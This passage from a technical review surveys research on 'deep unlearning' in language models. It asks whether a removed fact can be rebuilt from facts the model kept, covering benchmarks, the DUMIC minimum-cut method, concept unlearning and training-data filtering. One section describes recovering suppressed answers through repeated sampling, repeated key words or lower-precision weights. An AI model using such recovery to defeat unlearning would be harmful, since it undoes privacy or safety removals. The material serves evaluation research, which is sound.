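- An outsider can derive the target by asking the model for the two facts and combining them.
- The model can derive it if a question leads it through the two facts.
- The model does so unprompted. It names Wyatt in answer to a plain question about Camila's child, or uses his name in some other task, although nobody told it to combine anything.

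The main experiments on deep unlearning support only the claim that outsiders can rebuild a removed fact from what the model retains. Most of the evidence about whether models can do this by themselves comes from models that had never unlearned anything.

### Forgetting one fact about an invented family

For the 2024 version of their benchmark, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people and gave them 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts: a birth year, a birthplace and a job for each person. To make the families realistic, they gave each couple one to four children and had most children share a birthplace with a parent. They then fine-tuned four language models (GPT2-XL, Phi-1.5, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B) on all 700 facts. The models have 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and are small and old by 2026 standards.

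The benchmark has 11 family relations. Wu and colleagues picked five facts from each, which gave 55 targets, and had each of four methods unlearn one target at a time. A fixed list of 48 rules determined which other facts implied each target. Two of the methods were gradient ascent and NPO. The other two first train a copy of the model on the target until it overfits. The *task vector* method then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights. *Who's Harry Potter* keeps the original weights and lowers the probability of each word that the overfitted copy rates as more likely than the original does.

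They scored the results by recall, the share of the closest minimal deep unlearning set that a method removed, and accuracy, the share of the facts outside that set that the model kept. Pushing a method harder raises recall and lowers accuracy, so they looked at how much accuracy was left once recall had reached 0.8:

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
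| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both measures with any model. Even with the best result, 0.77, the model lost almost a quarter of its other facts, about 160, to forget one. A recall of 0.8 is also a lenient standard, since only a recall of 1 guarantees that the remaining facts no longer imply the target.

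Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much loss, so the damage came from removing the supporting facts too. It is less clear why the supporting facts disappeared, because Wu and colleagues gave each method only the target and did not identify the facts that supported it. At a recall of 0.8, gradient ascent left the two Llama models with more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts. Wu and colleagues attribute this to similarity, since the targets were also family facts. If they are right, gradient ascent removed the supporting facts because they resembled the target, and for the same reason it removed many facts that did not support the target.

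Who's Harry Potter failed because it can only suppress words that became more likely in the overtrained copy. Most of the supporting facts don't contain such words, so even setting its strength to 100 million would not have removed any more of them.

None of the four methods used a retain set, though many developers would add one. A retain set would probably have protected the birthplaces and jobs, but it could also have protected the supporting facts, so the overall result might not have been better.

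A later version of the study adds a third measure, Success-DU, and tests real facts from MQuAKE, a dataset of multi-step questions based on Wikidata. As in the earlier version, current methods either leave the target derivable or remove too many unrelated facts.

The tests on the invented families used fixed rules for all the reasoning, so the results show only what an outsider could work out from the retained facts.

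### Real facts and a judge

Wei and colleagues replaced the invented families with real facts and the fixed rules with a judge. Their targets come from YAGO3-10, a collection of more than a million facts based largely on Wikipedia and Wikidata. For each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they chose 200 facts that the model already knew. They then looked for supporting facts before and after unlearning, in five steps:

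1. Start from the subject of the target and collect nearby people, places and organisations from YAGO3-10.
2. Ask the model whether the subject stands in a given relation to each of them, with the options yes, no and unknown.
3. Keep the facts to which the model answers yes with enough confidence.
4. Repeat the search from the newly found names, up to three steps from the start.
5. Give the facts on the resulting paths to a judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, which rates from 0 to 5 how strongly they support the target.

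The experiments measured the model's confidence by *entropy*, which is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one answer and 1 when it splits the probability evenly between two. A fact with an entropy above 1 doesn't count as known.

The effectiveness of an unlearning method is then the average, over all targets, of

(score before − score after) / score before.

If the judge's score falls from 5 to 2, for example, effectiveness is 0.6. A negative figure means the target became easier to infer. For comparison, the researchers also calculated effectiveness in the usual way, by showing the judge only the target and the model's confidence in it.

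They tested five methods in several versions, which makes 40 combinations of model, method and settings. In 33 of the 40, measured effectiveness was at least 20% lower once the judge could see the supporting facts. These percentages need some care, because many of the methods had hardly worked in the first place. When Llama trained on random labels in place of the right answers, effectiveness fell by 74%, but only from 0.027 to 0.007. A few of the combinations give a better idea of the range:

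| Model and method | Form of the forget examples | Effectiveness, target alone | Effectiveness, with supporting facts | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NPO | Sentences | 0.181 | 0.010 | 99% |
| Llama, NPO | Questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 94% |
| Llama, NegGrad+ | Questions | 0.956 | 0.904 | 18% |
| Qwen, SCRUB | Sentences | 0.715 | 0.516 | 75% |
| Qwen, NPO | Questions | 0.055 | 0.004 | 93% |

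NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on other data. SCRUB trains the model to depart from its original answers on the forget set and to match them on other data. In the table, NegGrad+ updated all the weights, while the other rows used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small number of added weights. The last column covers 2,000 facts that are about the same people and places but have no bearing on the targets.

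The second row is the best compromise of the five, but the same method with the same settings did almost nothing to Qwen. The third row's results look very good except in the last column. Wei and colleagues explain that unlearning with yes-or-no questions pushes the model directly away from the answer "yes". Their test for supporting facts uses the same kind of question, so a model that has learned to avoid "yes" will appear to have forgotten nearly everything, even if it might still give the answer to an open question.

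General tests don't detect this damage. After SCRUB updated all of Llama's weights using question examples, only 14.5% of the nearby answers were unchanged, yet the model scored slightly higher than before on standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

One of their cases concerns Brookfield Place, an office complex in Toronto. The target was that the firm B+H Architects created it. After unlearning, the entropy of this fact rose from 0.252 to 1.127, so by the usual standard the model had forgotten it. But it still knew two other facts:

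- B+H Architects is known for Brookfield Office Properties (entropy 0.512, up from 0.134).
- Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place (entropy 0.441, up from 0.110).

From these, the judge inferred that the firm had created the building. Unlearning had lowered the model's confidence in both supporting facts, but not enough to remove either from the list. The inference is likely but not certain, because a property company owns many buildings and the architects could have become known for a different one. None of the 48 family rules covers this kind of inference, so a test with fixed rules would have passed this model.

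Wei and colleagues also report recall, the share of the original supporting facts that the model retains. In the successful run of NPO on Llama it was 0.063, so about 94% of the supporting facts were gone. Lower is better for this measure, whereas higher is better for the recall that Wu and colleagues report, so comparing the two studies requires reversing one of the figures.

These results depend on the judge's ratings. To check them, the researchers hid some of the supporting facts at random for 50 targets and had three PhD students rate the same cases. The students' average ratings correlated strongly with the judge's. When the judge gave the higher rating, the case often involved 50 to 100 facts, and the students had probably missed some of the routes to the target. When the students gave the higher rating, the judge had typically missed an inference of several steps. Both the students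 and the judge may therefore underestimate what a patient outsider could find. The researchers also read the judge's explanations in 50 cases and found no use of outside knowledge. This is reassuring, but a judge trained on text about Brookfield Place could still accept the inference more readily without mentioning why.

The results also depend on the minimum confidence the model must have in a fact for it to count. With a stricter threshold, the judge received fewer supporting facts, and unlearning looked more effective. Facts in which the model has lower confidence can therefore still be used to infer the target fact, and a test that ignores them will overestimate how well unlearning worked.

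As with the invented families, the unlearned model only answered separate questions. A different, stronger model did the reasoning, so this too is evidence about whether outsiders can rebuild the removed fact from the unlearned model's answers.

### Questions that use the target without naming it

Other tests check whether the unlearned model itself can still reason from the target fact to other facts, rather than from other facts to the target. In an example from *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, a benchmark from August 2026, the target is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and the question is on which continent he held citizenship. A model that answers "Europe" has probably used his French citizenship as a hidden step.

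The benchmark has six kinds of question, each based on a rule of inference. With the Flores family, they could look like this:

| Kind of reasoning | Example when the target is that Camila's child is Wyatt |
|---|---|
| Chaining facts (hypothetical syllogism) | In which city was Camila's child born? |
| Applying a rule (*modus ponens*) | Wyatt's parents may collect him from school. May Camila? |
| Swapping names (Leibniz's law) | Who is Cami Flores's child? |
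| Finding what is shared (conjunctive composition) | Which child do Camila and Xavier have in common? |
| Elimination (disjunctive syllogism) | Which child of Camila's is neither Leo nor Ana? |
| Denying a consequence (*modus tollens*) | If Rosa were Wyatt's mother, his mother's surname wouldn't be Flores. Is she his mother? |

The real questions come from MQuAKE and the Harry Potter books. GPT-4o wrote them under instructions not to reveal the forgotten fact. Another language model then broke each question back into its steps, and the researchers discarded any question whose steps didn't match the original facts. They tested six unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B.

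The score, called forget quality, is

1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before).

It is 100% if the model no longer answers any of the questions correctly and 0 if unlearning made no difference. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1:

| Method | Direct questions | Chaining | *Modus tollens* | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 88.6 | 33.3 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 26.8 | 31.4 |
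| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 27.6 | 34.9 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | −43.9 | 71.0 |

Attention shifting trains the model to attend less to the important words in the forget set. The method's negative scores mean the model answered more of those questions correctly after unlearning than before.

Indirect questions do not always reveal more than direct ones. Across the six methods and three models, chaining questions had lower forget quality than direct questions in only 10 of 18 cases. But most methods have at least one kind of question they suppress poorly. For gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors, elimination was one of the two hardest kinds to suppress on every model, which an evaluator who tried only direct questions and chains would have missed.

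The scores can understate or overstate how much a model has forgotten. There are few continents, so a model that has forgotten Louis Joseph's citizenship might still guess "Europe" from his name alone and appear to remember it. A model can also fail a multi-step question because unlearning has damaged its reasoning. On Llama 3.1 and the MQuAKE facts, a method called PALU achieved an overall forget quality of 93%, but the model's score on a general reasoning test fell by half, so some of its apparent forgetting may be due to damaged reasoning.

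The benchmark also includes three ways of bringing suppressed answers back: sampling many answers instead of taking the most likely one, repeating the key words of the question, and storing the weights at lower precision. After gradient ascent on Llama 3.1, lower precision brought back 85.7% of the suppressed answers to direct questions and 88.5% of those to multi-step questions. With five of the six unlearning methods, the multi-step answers usually came back more often than the direct ones. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* attributes this to intact networks of related knowledge, which would let the model reconstruct what it had lost. A simpler explanation is that the target was only masked and never left the weights, as in the relearning experiments. A model that had lost the target could give these answers only by first rebuilding the target from its supporting facts, and the benchmark doesn't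 test whether this happens.

The same distinction applies to Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, who tested 13 methods on two models, Phi-1.3B and Llama 2 7B. They asked about each forgotten fact in new ways. If the target is that Prince Charles's son is Prince William, they would vary the question as follows:

- Rephrase it.
- Use another name for the subject, such as Charles Philip Arthur George.
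- Reverse it, by asking who Prince William's father is.
- Take it one step further, by asking for the birthday of Prince Charles's son.

Rephrasing and renaming test whether the target is still in the model, and the birthday question tests whether the model can still use it. Only the reversed question asks for a supporting fact. That fact is the counterpart of "Wyatt's mother is Camila" and directly implies the target.

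Wang, Jing and colleagues conclude that existing methods erase only the exact wording of a fact and leave paraphrases and related facts intact. But their figures for TOFU's fictitious authors suggest that gradient ascent barely removed the answers to the original questions either. After they used it to remove 5% of the data from Llama 2, the model gave the correct answers a length-adjusted probability of 83% with the original questions and 60% with rephrased ones. A model that had never seen those authors gave them 15% and 12%. The researchers had adjusted each method so that all of them preserved the model's other abilities about equally well, and at that setting most were too weak to remove much. These figures come from the 2025 version of the paper, and they published a revised version in July 2026.

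The paper has better evidence from inside the models. Each layer of a language model can be used to rank the words the model would produce next if it stopped there. In a model that had undergone gradient ascent, the first word of the correct answer rose quickly through this ranking in the middle layers, so the model was still retrieving the fact. The paper's own method, which trains the model to respond as if it couldn't recognise the subject's name, reduced the 83% to 39%, still well above the 15% for a model that never knew the fact.

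### Combining facts inside the model

If the target really has gone, whether a model can rebuild it depends on how well it combines the facts it has kept. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied this in two ordinary models that had not unlearned anything, GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B. They took MQuAKE questions that require two, three or four facts and also asked for each fact separately. Their counts show how often a model that knew every one of the facts also answered the combined question:

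| Facts to combine | GPT-J | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 233 of 531 (44%) | 609 of 1,029 (59%) |
| Three | 133 of 499 (27%) | 330 of 807 (41%) |
| Four | 42 of 220 (19%) | 275 of 672 (41%) |

Llama 3 thus failed on 41% of the two-step questions although it had learned both facts. Its successes don't necessarily show that it combined them. MQuAKE is about real people and places, so the final answer may have been in the model's training data or been possible to guess. That could explain why Llama 3 did so well here, even though *Physics of Language Models* found that the ability to combine facts internally had barely emerged in models of the same size.

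The questions also help the model a great deal by indicating which facts to combine. For example, "On which continent is the country of which Louis Joseph was a citizen?" tells the model to find his country and then its continent. "Who is Camila's child?" doesn't mention a husband or a father, so to rebuild the target the model has to think of going through Xavier by itself, and the experiments don't test whether it can. The figures are therefore evidence that a model can combine facts when the question states how they connect. Larger models, or models that write out their reasoning, would very likely do better.

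Liu and colleagues also tested the common view that the models work through the steps in order, with earlier layers finding the country and later layers the continent. They copied a model's internal state at a given layer into a different prompt and recorded which name the model then produced. If the steps happen in order, the names in the middle of the chain should become readable before the final answer does.

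Intermediate and final answers became readable in roughly the expected order when a question combined two facts, but often not when it combined more. For four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, at the last word of the question. The first intermediate name became readable only at layer 5.6, at the last word of the subject's name. The researchers propose that the early layers recall many associated facts at once and that later layers select an answer from them. Disturbing this early recall made the correct answer less likely, so the model seems to use it. The early recall mattered more in the weaker model and in longer chains.

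This complicates the idea of cutting a chain of support, because even after a complete cut the model may still name Wyatt if it produces his name by association with Camila's rather than through a sequence of steps. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work in which models could still answer some multi-step questions after the first fact in the chain had been removed. Such a model may have memorised a shortcut, or the removal may have been superficial. In either case, a developer who has found a minimal cut still needs to test the model on the target fact itself.

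### Facts that no training text states

The clearest evidence that models can infer things unprompted comes from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), in which Treutlein and colleagues asked whether removing dangerous facts from the training data is enough if hints remain scattered across other documents. In one test, they fine-tuned a model only on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code name. The model could then say that the coded city was Paris, without any distances in the prompt and without writing out its reasoning. It could also use this knowledge to answer other questions about the city. Models trained only on the results of individual coin tosses could likewise tell whether the coin was biased.

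Nobody told these models to combine the distances, and no document stated the answer, so this result comes closest to supporting the claim that a model rebuilds a fact unprompted. But the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and when the hidden pattern was complicated. The models also had many distances to the same city, each of which further narrowed down its location, whereas the Flores case has only two facts, neither of which suggests the answer without the other.

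The timing also differs, because these models drew their conclusion while training on the hints, whereas a model that has unlearned a fact keeps the supporting facts it already had. The difference is smaller if the developer uses a retain set, since training repeatedly on the marriage and the father to preserve them is a little like the training in this experiment. A retain set that contains enough clues to a target might teach the model the target again while the developer is using the forget set to remove it. This possibility is worth testing, particularly for facts with many weak clues, such as who runs a company.

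None of these studies tests whether a model that has truly lost a target fact rebuilds it from the facts it kept. This is hard to test because researchers can't easily confirm that the target is gone. If an unlearned model names Wyatt, it may have inferred the name from the facts about the marriage and the father, or the original fact may still be in its weights.

Comparing two models could help separate these explanations. One would learn the supporting facts and the target, then unlearn the target. The other would learn only the supporting facts. The invented families of Wu and colleagues would suit this test because no model can have read about them before. If both models named Camila's child equally often, reconstruction would be enough to explain the answers. If the unlearned model named the child more often, some of the target would probably have survived. Running the comparison with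 and without an instruction to reason step by step would also show whether the model rebuilds the fact only when told to reason.

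## Methods that remove the supporting facts

Most unlearning methods train a model to forget a list of facts that the developer supplies, so a developer who wants to remove the supporting facts has to find them first. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang and colleagues automate that search with a method called DUMIC ("deep unlearning via minimum inferential cuts").

### From a target to a cut

DUMIC treats each fact as a link between two names. "Camila's husband is Xavier" links Camila to Xavier. If the target is that Camila's child is Wyatt, the method looks for chains of links that lead from Camila to Wyatt:

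1. Ask the model for facts about Camila and collect the names in its answer.
2. Add names that the answer leaves out but that the model's inner layers point to. A tool called the Jacobian lens translates the internal state of a layer into likely words.
3. Ask the model how each name is related to Camila, and drop the names for which it gives no relation.
4. Repeat from each new name, up to a maximum chain length. At the last step, ask only about the link to Wyatt.
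5. Have a language model judge whether the facts in each completed chain support the target by themselves, and discard the chains that don't.
6. Turn the remaining facts into multiple-choice questions, with "Unknown" as an option. Keep a chain only if the original model answers all its questions correctly and with enough confidence.
7. Merge the surviving chains into one graph and find the links with the lowest total confidence whose removal disconnects Camila from Wyatt.

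The developer then unlearns the target and the selected facts with any ordinary method, such as NPO.

Suppose the search finds these five facts about the Flores family:

| Fact | Model's confidence |
|---|---|
| A: Camila's husband is Xavier | 0.95 |
| B: Wyatt's father is Xavier | 0.60 |
| M: Zoe's mother is Camila | 0.90 |
| S: Wyatt's sister is Zoe | 0.70 |
| F: Zoe's father is Xavier | 0.55 |

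It also finds that Camila works at a clinic and that Wyatt was born there. The judge discards that chain, because many children are born at the clinic. Three chains remain: A–B, M–S and A–F–S. There are four ways to break all of them without removing anything unnecessary:

| Facts removed | Total confidence |
|---|---|
| B, S | 1.30 |
| A, S | 1.65 |
| A, M | 1.85 |
| B, F, M | 2.05 |

DUMIC selects B and S for removal. The model retains the facts about Camila's marriage and both of Zoe's parents, but can no longer reach Wyatt through any relative. Picking the least certain fact from each chain separately would also have removed F, which can stay because removing S already breaks the third chain.

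The merging in step 7 makes the choice much easier to compute. Finding the minimum-weight set that breaks every chain on a list is NP-hard in general, whereas standard algorithms quickly find a minimum cut between two points in a graph. The search took an average of 80 seconds per target on Qwen3.5-27B and 158 seconds on Gemma4-31B-Base.

### Results on Harry Potter facts

To test DUMIC, Wang and colleagues built a reference graph of 4,122 facts from the seven Harry Potter books. From the facts each model had learned, they chose as targets the 100 with the most supporting chains. They then compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets plus every supporting fact the search found, and the targets plus the minimum cut. For Qwen, these sets held 100, 616 and 236 facts.

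Their measure of forgetting, the unlearning effectiveness score, has the same name as that of Wei and colleagues, but it relies on the model's confidence in the chains of the reference graph instead of a judge's ratings. A chain is as strong as its least certain fact, and its score is

1 − (confidence after unlearning / confidence before).

If the weakest fact in a chain falls from 0.60 to 0.30 and remains the weakest, the chain scores 0.5. A chain scores 1 if the model gets any fact in it wrong or answers "Unknown". The researchers averaged the scores over the chains for each target, then over targets. To measure damage to nearby knowledge, they asked about 30 facts within three links of each target and counted the answers that stayed the same.

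Each cell below gives the forgetting score, followed by the share of nearby answers unchanged:

| Model and training method | Target only | All supports found | Minimum cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, NPO | 0.794 / 0.889 | 0.965 / 0.647 | 0.926 / 0.777 |
| Qwen, NPO with retain set | 0.555 / 0.948 | 0.947 / 0.613 | 0.883 / 0.891 |
| Gemma, NPO | 0.568 / 0.897 | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.700 / 0.900 |
| Gemma, NPO with retain set | 0.387 / 0.926 | 0.999 / 0.196 | 0.583 / 0.844 |
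| Gemma, gradient ascent with retain set | 0.107 / 0.976 | 0.208 / 0.940 | 0.491 / 0.948 |

The minimum cut scored higher for forgetting than removing the targets alone, with all five training methods and both models. It usually did much less damage than removing all the supports. For Gemma with NPO and a retain set, removing all the supports broke nearly every chain but changed four in five nearby answers, while the cut changed about one in six.

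A broken model can also get a perfect forgetting score, because a model that gets everything wrong also gets the supporting facts wrong. When plain NPO removed all the supporting facts from Gemma, all its answers to nearby questions changed and its score on a reasoning test fell to zero.

In the last row of the table, removing all the supports scored less than half as much as removing only the minimum cut. This is odd because the minimum cut is part of the larger forget set, so removing all the supports should have broken at least as many chains. Training evidently doesn't delete exactly the facts on the list, and the choice of training method can matter as much as the choice of facts.

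Some of the gain also comes from having more forget examples. When the researchers expanded Qwen's target-only forget set to 236 examples, the same number as in the cut, plain NPO's forgetting score rose from 0.794 to 0.893. Using the cut instead added only another 0.033, and the share of unchanged nearby answers dropped from 0.870 to 0.777. With a retain set, the choice of facts mattered more. Compared with a target-only set of the same size, the cut raised forgetting from 0.716 to 0.883 and lowered nearby knowledge only from 0.924 to 0.891.

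The method also got worse as the number of targets grew. Average forgetting on Qwen fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. The added targets had fewer known supporting chains, so they should have been easier to cut off. Wang and colleagues suggest the search may have found a smaller share of their chains. That can't be the whole explanation, because with 200 targets gradient ascent still scored 0.84 while SimNPO, a simpler relative of NPO, scored 0.49.

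Unlearning only the targets can strengthen the supporting facts. When the researchers used LoRA, gradient ascent with a retain set scored −0.643 on Qwen, so the model had become more confident in many of the supporting chains. Adding the minimum cut to the forget set raised the score to 0.548.

None of these scores shows that a target can no longer be derived. The reference graph has about 32 chains per target for Qwen, so an average of 0.926 would allow two of them to remain at full strength, and one is enough to infer the target. The score also leaves out the model's confidence in the target. The test of nearby knowledge excludes each target's own supporting facts, so it doesn't check whether the model kept A, M and F, even though the purpose of choosing a small cut is to keep them.

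### Where the cut differs from a contraction

In contraction theory terms, DUMIC tries to remove a minimal cut through the kernels, which would leave a remainder, but it falls short in several ways.

The most serious limitation is that the method can cut only the chains it finds. The search kept 2,618 chains for Qwen and 1,376 for Gemma, compared with 3,197 and 2,794 from the reference graph. Without the names decoded from the inner layers, it would have kept only 2,218 and 828. It found at least one chain for 96% of the targets on Qwen and 93% on Gemma, but cutting only some of a target's chains may leave the others intact. The search also ignores chains below a minimum length. If that minimum is two facts, it misses "Wyatt's mother is Camila", which implies the target by itself. Xu and colleagues argue in their survey that a claim of removal is unsupported while any path remains untested,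 even if every tested path passes.

Merging the chains can make the cut larger than it needs to be. Suppose the target is that Camila has worked in Lima, and the model holds four facts:

- Camila has worked at Acme's head office (confidence 0.5).
- Acme's head office is in Lima (0.9).
- Camila has worked at Acme's laboratory (0.9).
- Acme's laboratory is in Lima (0.5).

The facts about the head office imply the target, and so do the facts about the laboratory. Removing the two facts with confidence 0.5 breaks both chains while removing the least total confidence, 1.0. The remaining facts, that Camila worked at the laboratory and that the head office is in Lima, don't imply that she worked in Lima. But in the merged graph they still connect Camila to Lima through Acme, so DUMIC has to remove either both facts about where she worked or both facts about where the buildings are, which raises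 the total to 1.4. With longer chains, it can need to remove two facts when removing one would be enough. The merged graph makes the computation easier but leads to these extra removals, which a developer could reduce by testing afterwards whether any removed fact can safely be restored, as in the pruning step of Wu and colleagues.

DUMIC also misses support that doesn't form a chain. Suppose the model retains the facts that Zoe's mother is Camila and that Zoe is Wyatt's half-sister. Half-siblings share one parent, which could be the father, so the judge may well discard this chain. But if the model also retains the facts that Zoe's father is Leo and Wyatt's is Xavier, the shared parent must be Camila. The facts about the fathers are outside the chain, and the judge is never given them together with it. DUMIC misses support by elimination for the same reason, because "Wyatt's mother is not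 Rosa" doesn't link Camila to anyone. According to *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, earlier benchmarks with multi-step questions also concentrate on chains, so a method could pass them despite this gap.

Confidence, used as the weight on removing each fact, is a doubtful stand-in for entrenchment, and it may affect the cut less than it seems to. Wang and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy and consider thresholds of up to one bit. At one bit, the correct answer to any fact that passes the threshold has a probability of at least 0.5, so no fact weighs more than twice as much as another. Minimizing the total weight of the cut is therefore close to minimizing the number of facts removed.

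The forgetting score also favours removing the facts the model is least confident in. It treats a chain's confidence as that of its least certain fact, so weakening that fact lowers the chain's confidence immediately. Weakening a more certain fact has no effect until it drops below the least certain one or the model starts to get it wrong. Because the selection rule and the test both depend on the model's confidence, a rule that removed the least useful facts might look worse on this test even if it protected the target just as well. The algorithm doesn't require confidence as the weight. A developer could instead weight each fact by its judged value to users and run the same cut.

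### Removing everything about a person

A developer can avoid most of the search by removing every fact that mentions Camila. Every chain from her starts with such a fact, so this breaks all of them, including those nobody has found. In the small graph, this means removing A and M, which is a greater loss than removing B and S.

In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025) define a concept as all the triples in which a given name is the subject or object. They ask for both *node unlearning*, where the model shouldn't name the person when given facts about them, and *edge unlearning*, where it shouldn't give the facts when given the name. The model may still repeat what the prompt states.

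One method has the model write out what it knows about the person to be forgotten. Before training, the original model writes passages about the person. In each round of training, the current model also lists facts about the person as subject-relation-object triples, and the original model checks them. Training then suppresses both the passages and the confirmed triples. Because the model writes a new list each round, later lists can include facts that earlier ones missed.

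They tried this on 30 real people. On Mistral-7B, combined with gradient ascent, it reduced accuracy on both kinds of question to zero, while the model still answered 84.0% of the questions about other people's attributes that it could answer before. Plain gradient ascent on Wikipedia text also reduced accuracy on the targets to zero, but the model could then answer only 12.4% of the questions about others. After training on triples alone, the model could still name the person from a description 80.1% of the time. Training on passages alone made it forget the person, but it kept only 33.1% of the facts about others.

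The listed triples covered 38.0% of the facts the model was known to hold about each person, yet the model failed every direct question. When Yamashita and colleagues supplied a list of relations to ask about, coverage rose to 88.0% and the model kept more of its other knowledge. They did not test whether the model's remaining knowledge still implied the removed facts, and they acknowledge that their definition extends only one link from the person. The definition also suits someone who wants the model to forget them entirely better than someone who objects to one fact.

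*From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also starts with only a person's name, partly because people who must submit a forget set have to disclose the information they want erased. Its system, MAGE, prompts the model repeatedly, keeps the names that recur, and follows the strongest associations to write its own forget set. With NPO, it cut a model's score on questions about famous people from 0.678 to 0.330, but the score on related people also fell, from 0.690 to 0.404. MAGE selects the model's strongest associations with a person, which may not be the facts that support a particular target.

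*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach. It combines NPO on the target with ordinary training on ten neighbouring facts, to stop the damage from spreading. On Llama 3 8B, this achieved a perfect forgetting score of 1.000 on both direct and multi-step questions, compared with 0.635 and 0.406 for NPO alone, and accuracy on distant facts dropped only from 0.728 to 0.698. The forgetting score was lower on reversed questions, at 0.725. These tests measure only the model's own answers, so they don't show what an outsider could infer. As with any retain set, the ten neighbouring facts may well include some that support the target.

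### Pushing the weights further

In *UIPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to remove supporting facts without identifying them. In their example, a hospital patient named John has diabetes. A model that has unlearned this may still retain the facts that John needs regular insulin and that insulin is a standard treatment for diabetes.

Their method relies on geometry. Unlearning a fact moves the model's weights in some direction. If a related fact is stored in a similar way, forgetting it would require a similar movement, so unlearning the first fact partly unlearns the second. UIPE takes the total change v that unlearning has made to the original weights θ₀ and stretches it:

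θ = θ₀ + (1 + α) · v

where α is a positive number that the developer chooses by hand. The more closely a related fact's direction matches v, the more the stretching affects it.

On TOFU's fictitious authors, this helped several methods when the forget set was 1% of the data, and one of them reached nearly perfect forgetting with little loss of general ability. When the forget set was 10%, it slightly improved three of the four methods and did not improve the fourth. Setting α too high can also damage unrelated knowledge.

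In principle, the problem with UIPE is that it weakens facts that resemble the target, which aren't always the facts that imply it. "John needs insulin" resembles the target, so UIPE would probably weaken it, which is the right choice because the general fact about insulin should stay. But it would also weaken other facts about John's health that reveal nothing about diabetes, and it might miss a supporting fact stored quite differently. UIPE also doesn't check whether any complete set of supporting facts remains. Li and colleagues use a narrower method against a different leak, rewordings of the target. They add the model's own most confident answers to the forget examples, which suppresses the rewordings but leaves in place any pair of facts that together imply the target.

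The paper on UIPE also reports an experiment that bears on whether models rebuild facts by themselves. The researchers invented 12 people and wrote pairs of questions and answers in which one fact could be inferred from the other. They then compared three versions of Llama 2 7B:

| Facts learned | Facts unlearned | How well it forgot the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets and related facts | Targets | Worst |
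| Targets | Targets | Better |
| Targets and related facts | Targets and related facts | Better |

They conclude that the first model used the related facts to reconstruct the targets. Their geometry suggests another explanation. If related facts have similar directions, learning them also reinforces the targets, which would make the targets harder to remove even if the model never inferred anything. The third model fits this explanation too, since unlearning the related facts would further weaken the targets. Testing a model trained only on the related facts would have helped distinguish the explanations.

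### How the model learned the facts

Every method that targets particular facts assumes that training can remove one fact and leave related ones intact. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, found that whether it can depends on the text from which the model learned the facts. They added new wordings to the invented families and TOFU, taught three models the same facts in different forms, and then unlearned some of them with gradient ascent or task vectors.

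Selectivity is measured on a scale where 0.5 means that targets and other facts disappear at the same rate, and higher is better. In 44 of 48 comparisons, models that had learned each fact from several paraphrases scored at least as high as models that had seen one sentence per fact. The differences were often small, such as 0.63 against 0.62. Varied wording made removal slightly more precise in these comparisons, although it might be expected to make a fact harder to remove.

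Unlearning was less selective when the models had learned the family facts from short biographies, which mixed several facts in one passage. Selectivity was mostly close to 0.5, meaning that unlearning a few facts removed the rest of the biography about as fast. Selectivity improved when the researchers unlearned everything about 12 people instead of scattered facts. It also rose by 0.09 to 0.14, in one case from 0.56 to 0.69, when each biography was a plain series of separate sentences.

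This may make minimum cuts hard to carry out in practice. A cut removes "Wyatt's father is Xavier" and spares the marriage, although real text is likely to mention both in the same paragraph. A developer might do better to penalize separating facts that usually occur together, or to remove all of a person's facts, since the request would then cover the same facts as the text. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri recommend rewriting training data so that facts likely to be unlearned appear separately from others. They tested only fine-tuned models, so it is uncertain how far this applies to facts learned in pretraining.

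### Filtering before training

If a developer knows in advance what a model shouldn't learn, they can remove it from the training text. This has a clear advantage for contraction, because the text is an explicit record that the developer can search, unlike the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes such a filter for text related to biological weapons. A list of keywords clears more than 90% of documents, and a small classifier checks most of the others. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used for training.

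However, filtering out a target fact may not remove the facts that support it. *Connecting the Dots* showed that a model can infer a fact from hints scattered across documents that never state it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which researchers removed the relevant sentences and trained models again. Removing or anonymising mentions of a name suppresses the learning of facts about it. But in one of these studies, models still recalled some facts even though the two names involved never occurred together in the training text. The researchers attributed this partly to typical answers that the model could guess and partly to transfer from related facts.

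*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that removing every training sequence that shares a run of words with a text doesn't always stop the model from completing that text verbatim. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues formally that after complete filtering, the weights contain no information about a fresh sample of the harmful data, but what the model learned from safe data can still help it with the harmful task. In contraction terms, the filter has removed the target from the base, but the target may still be in the closure.

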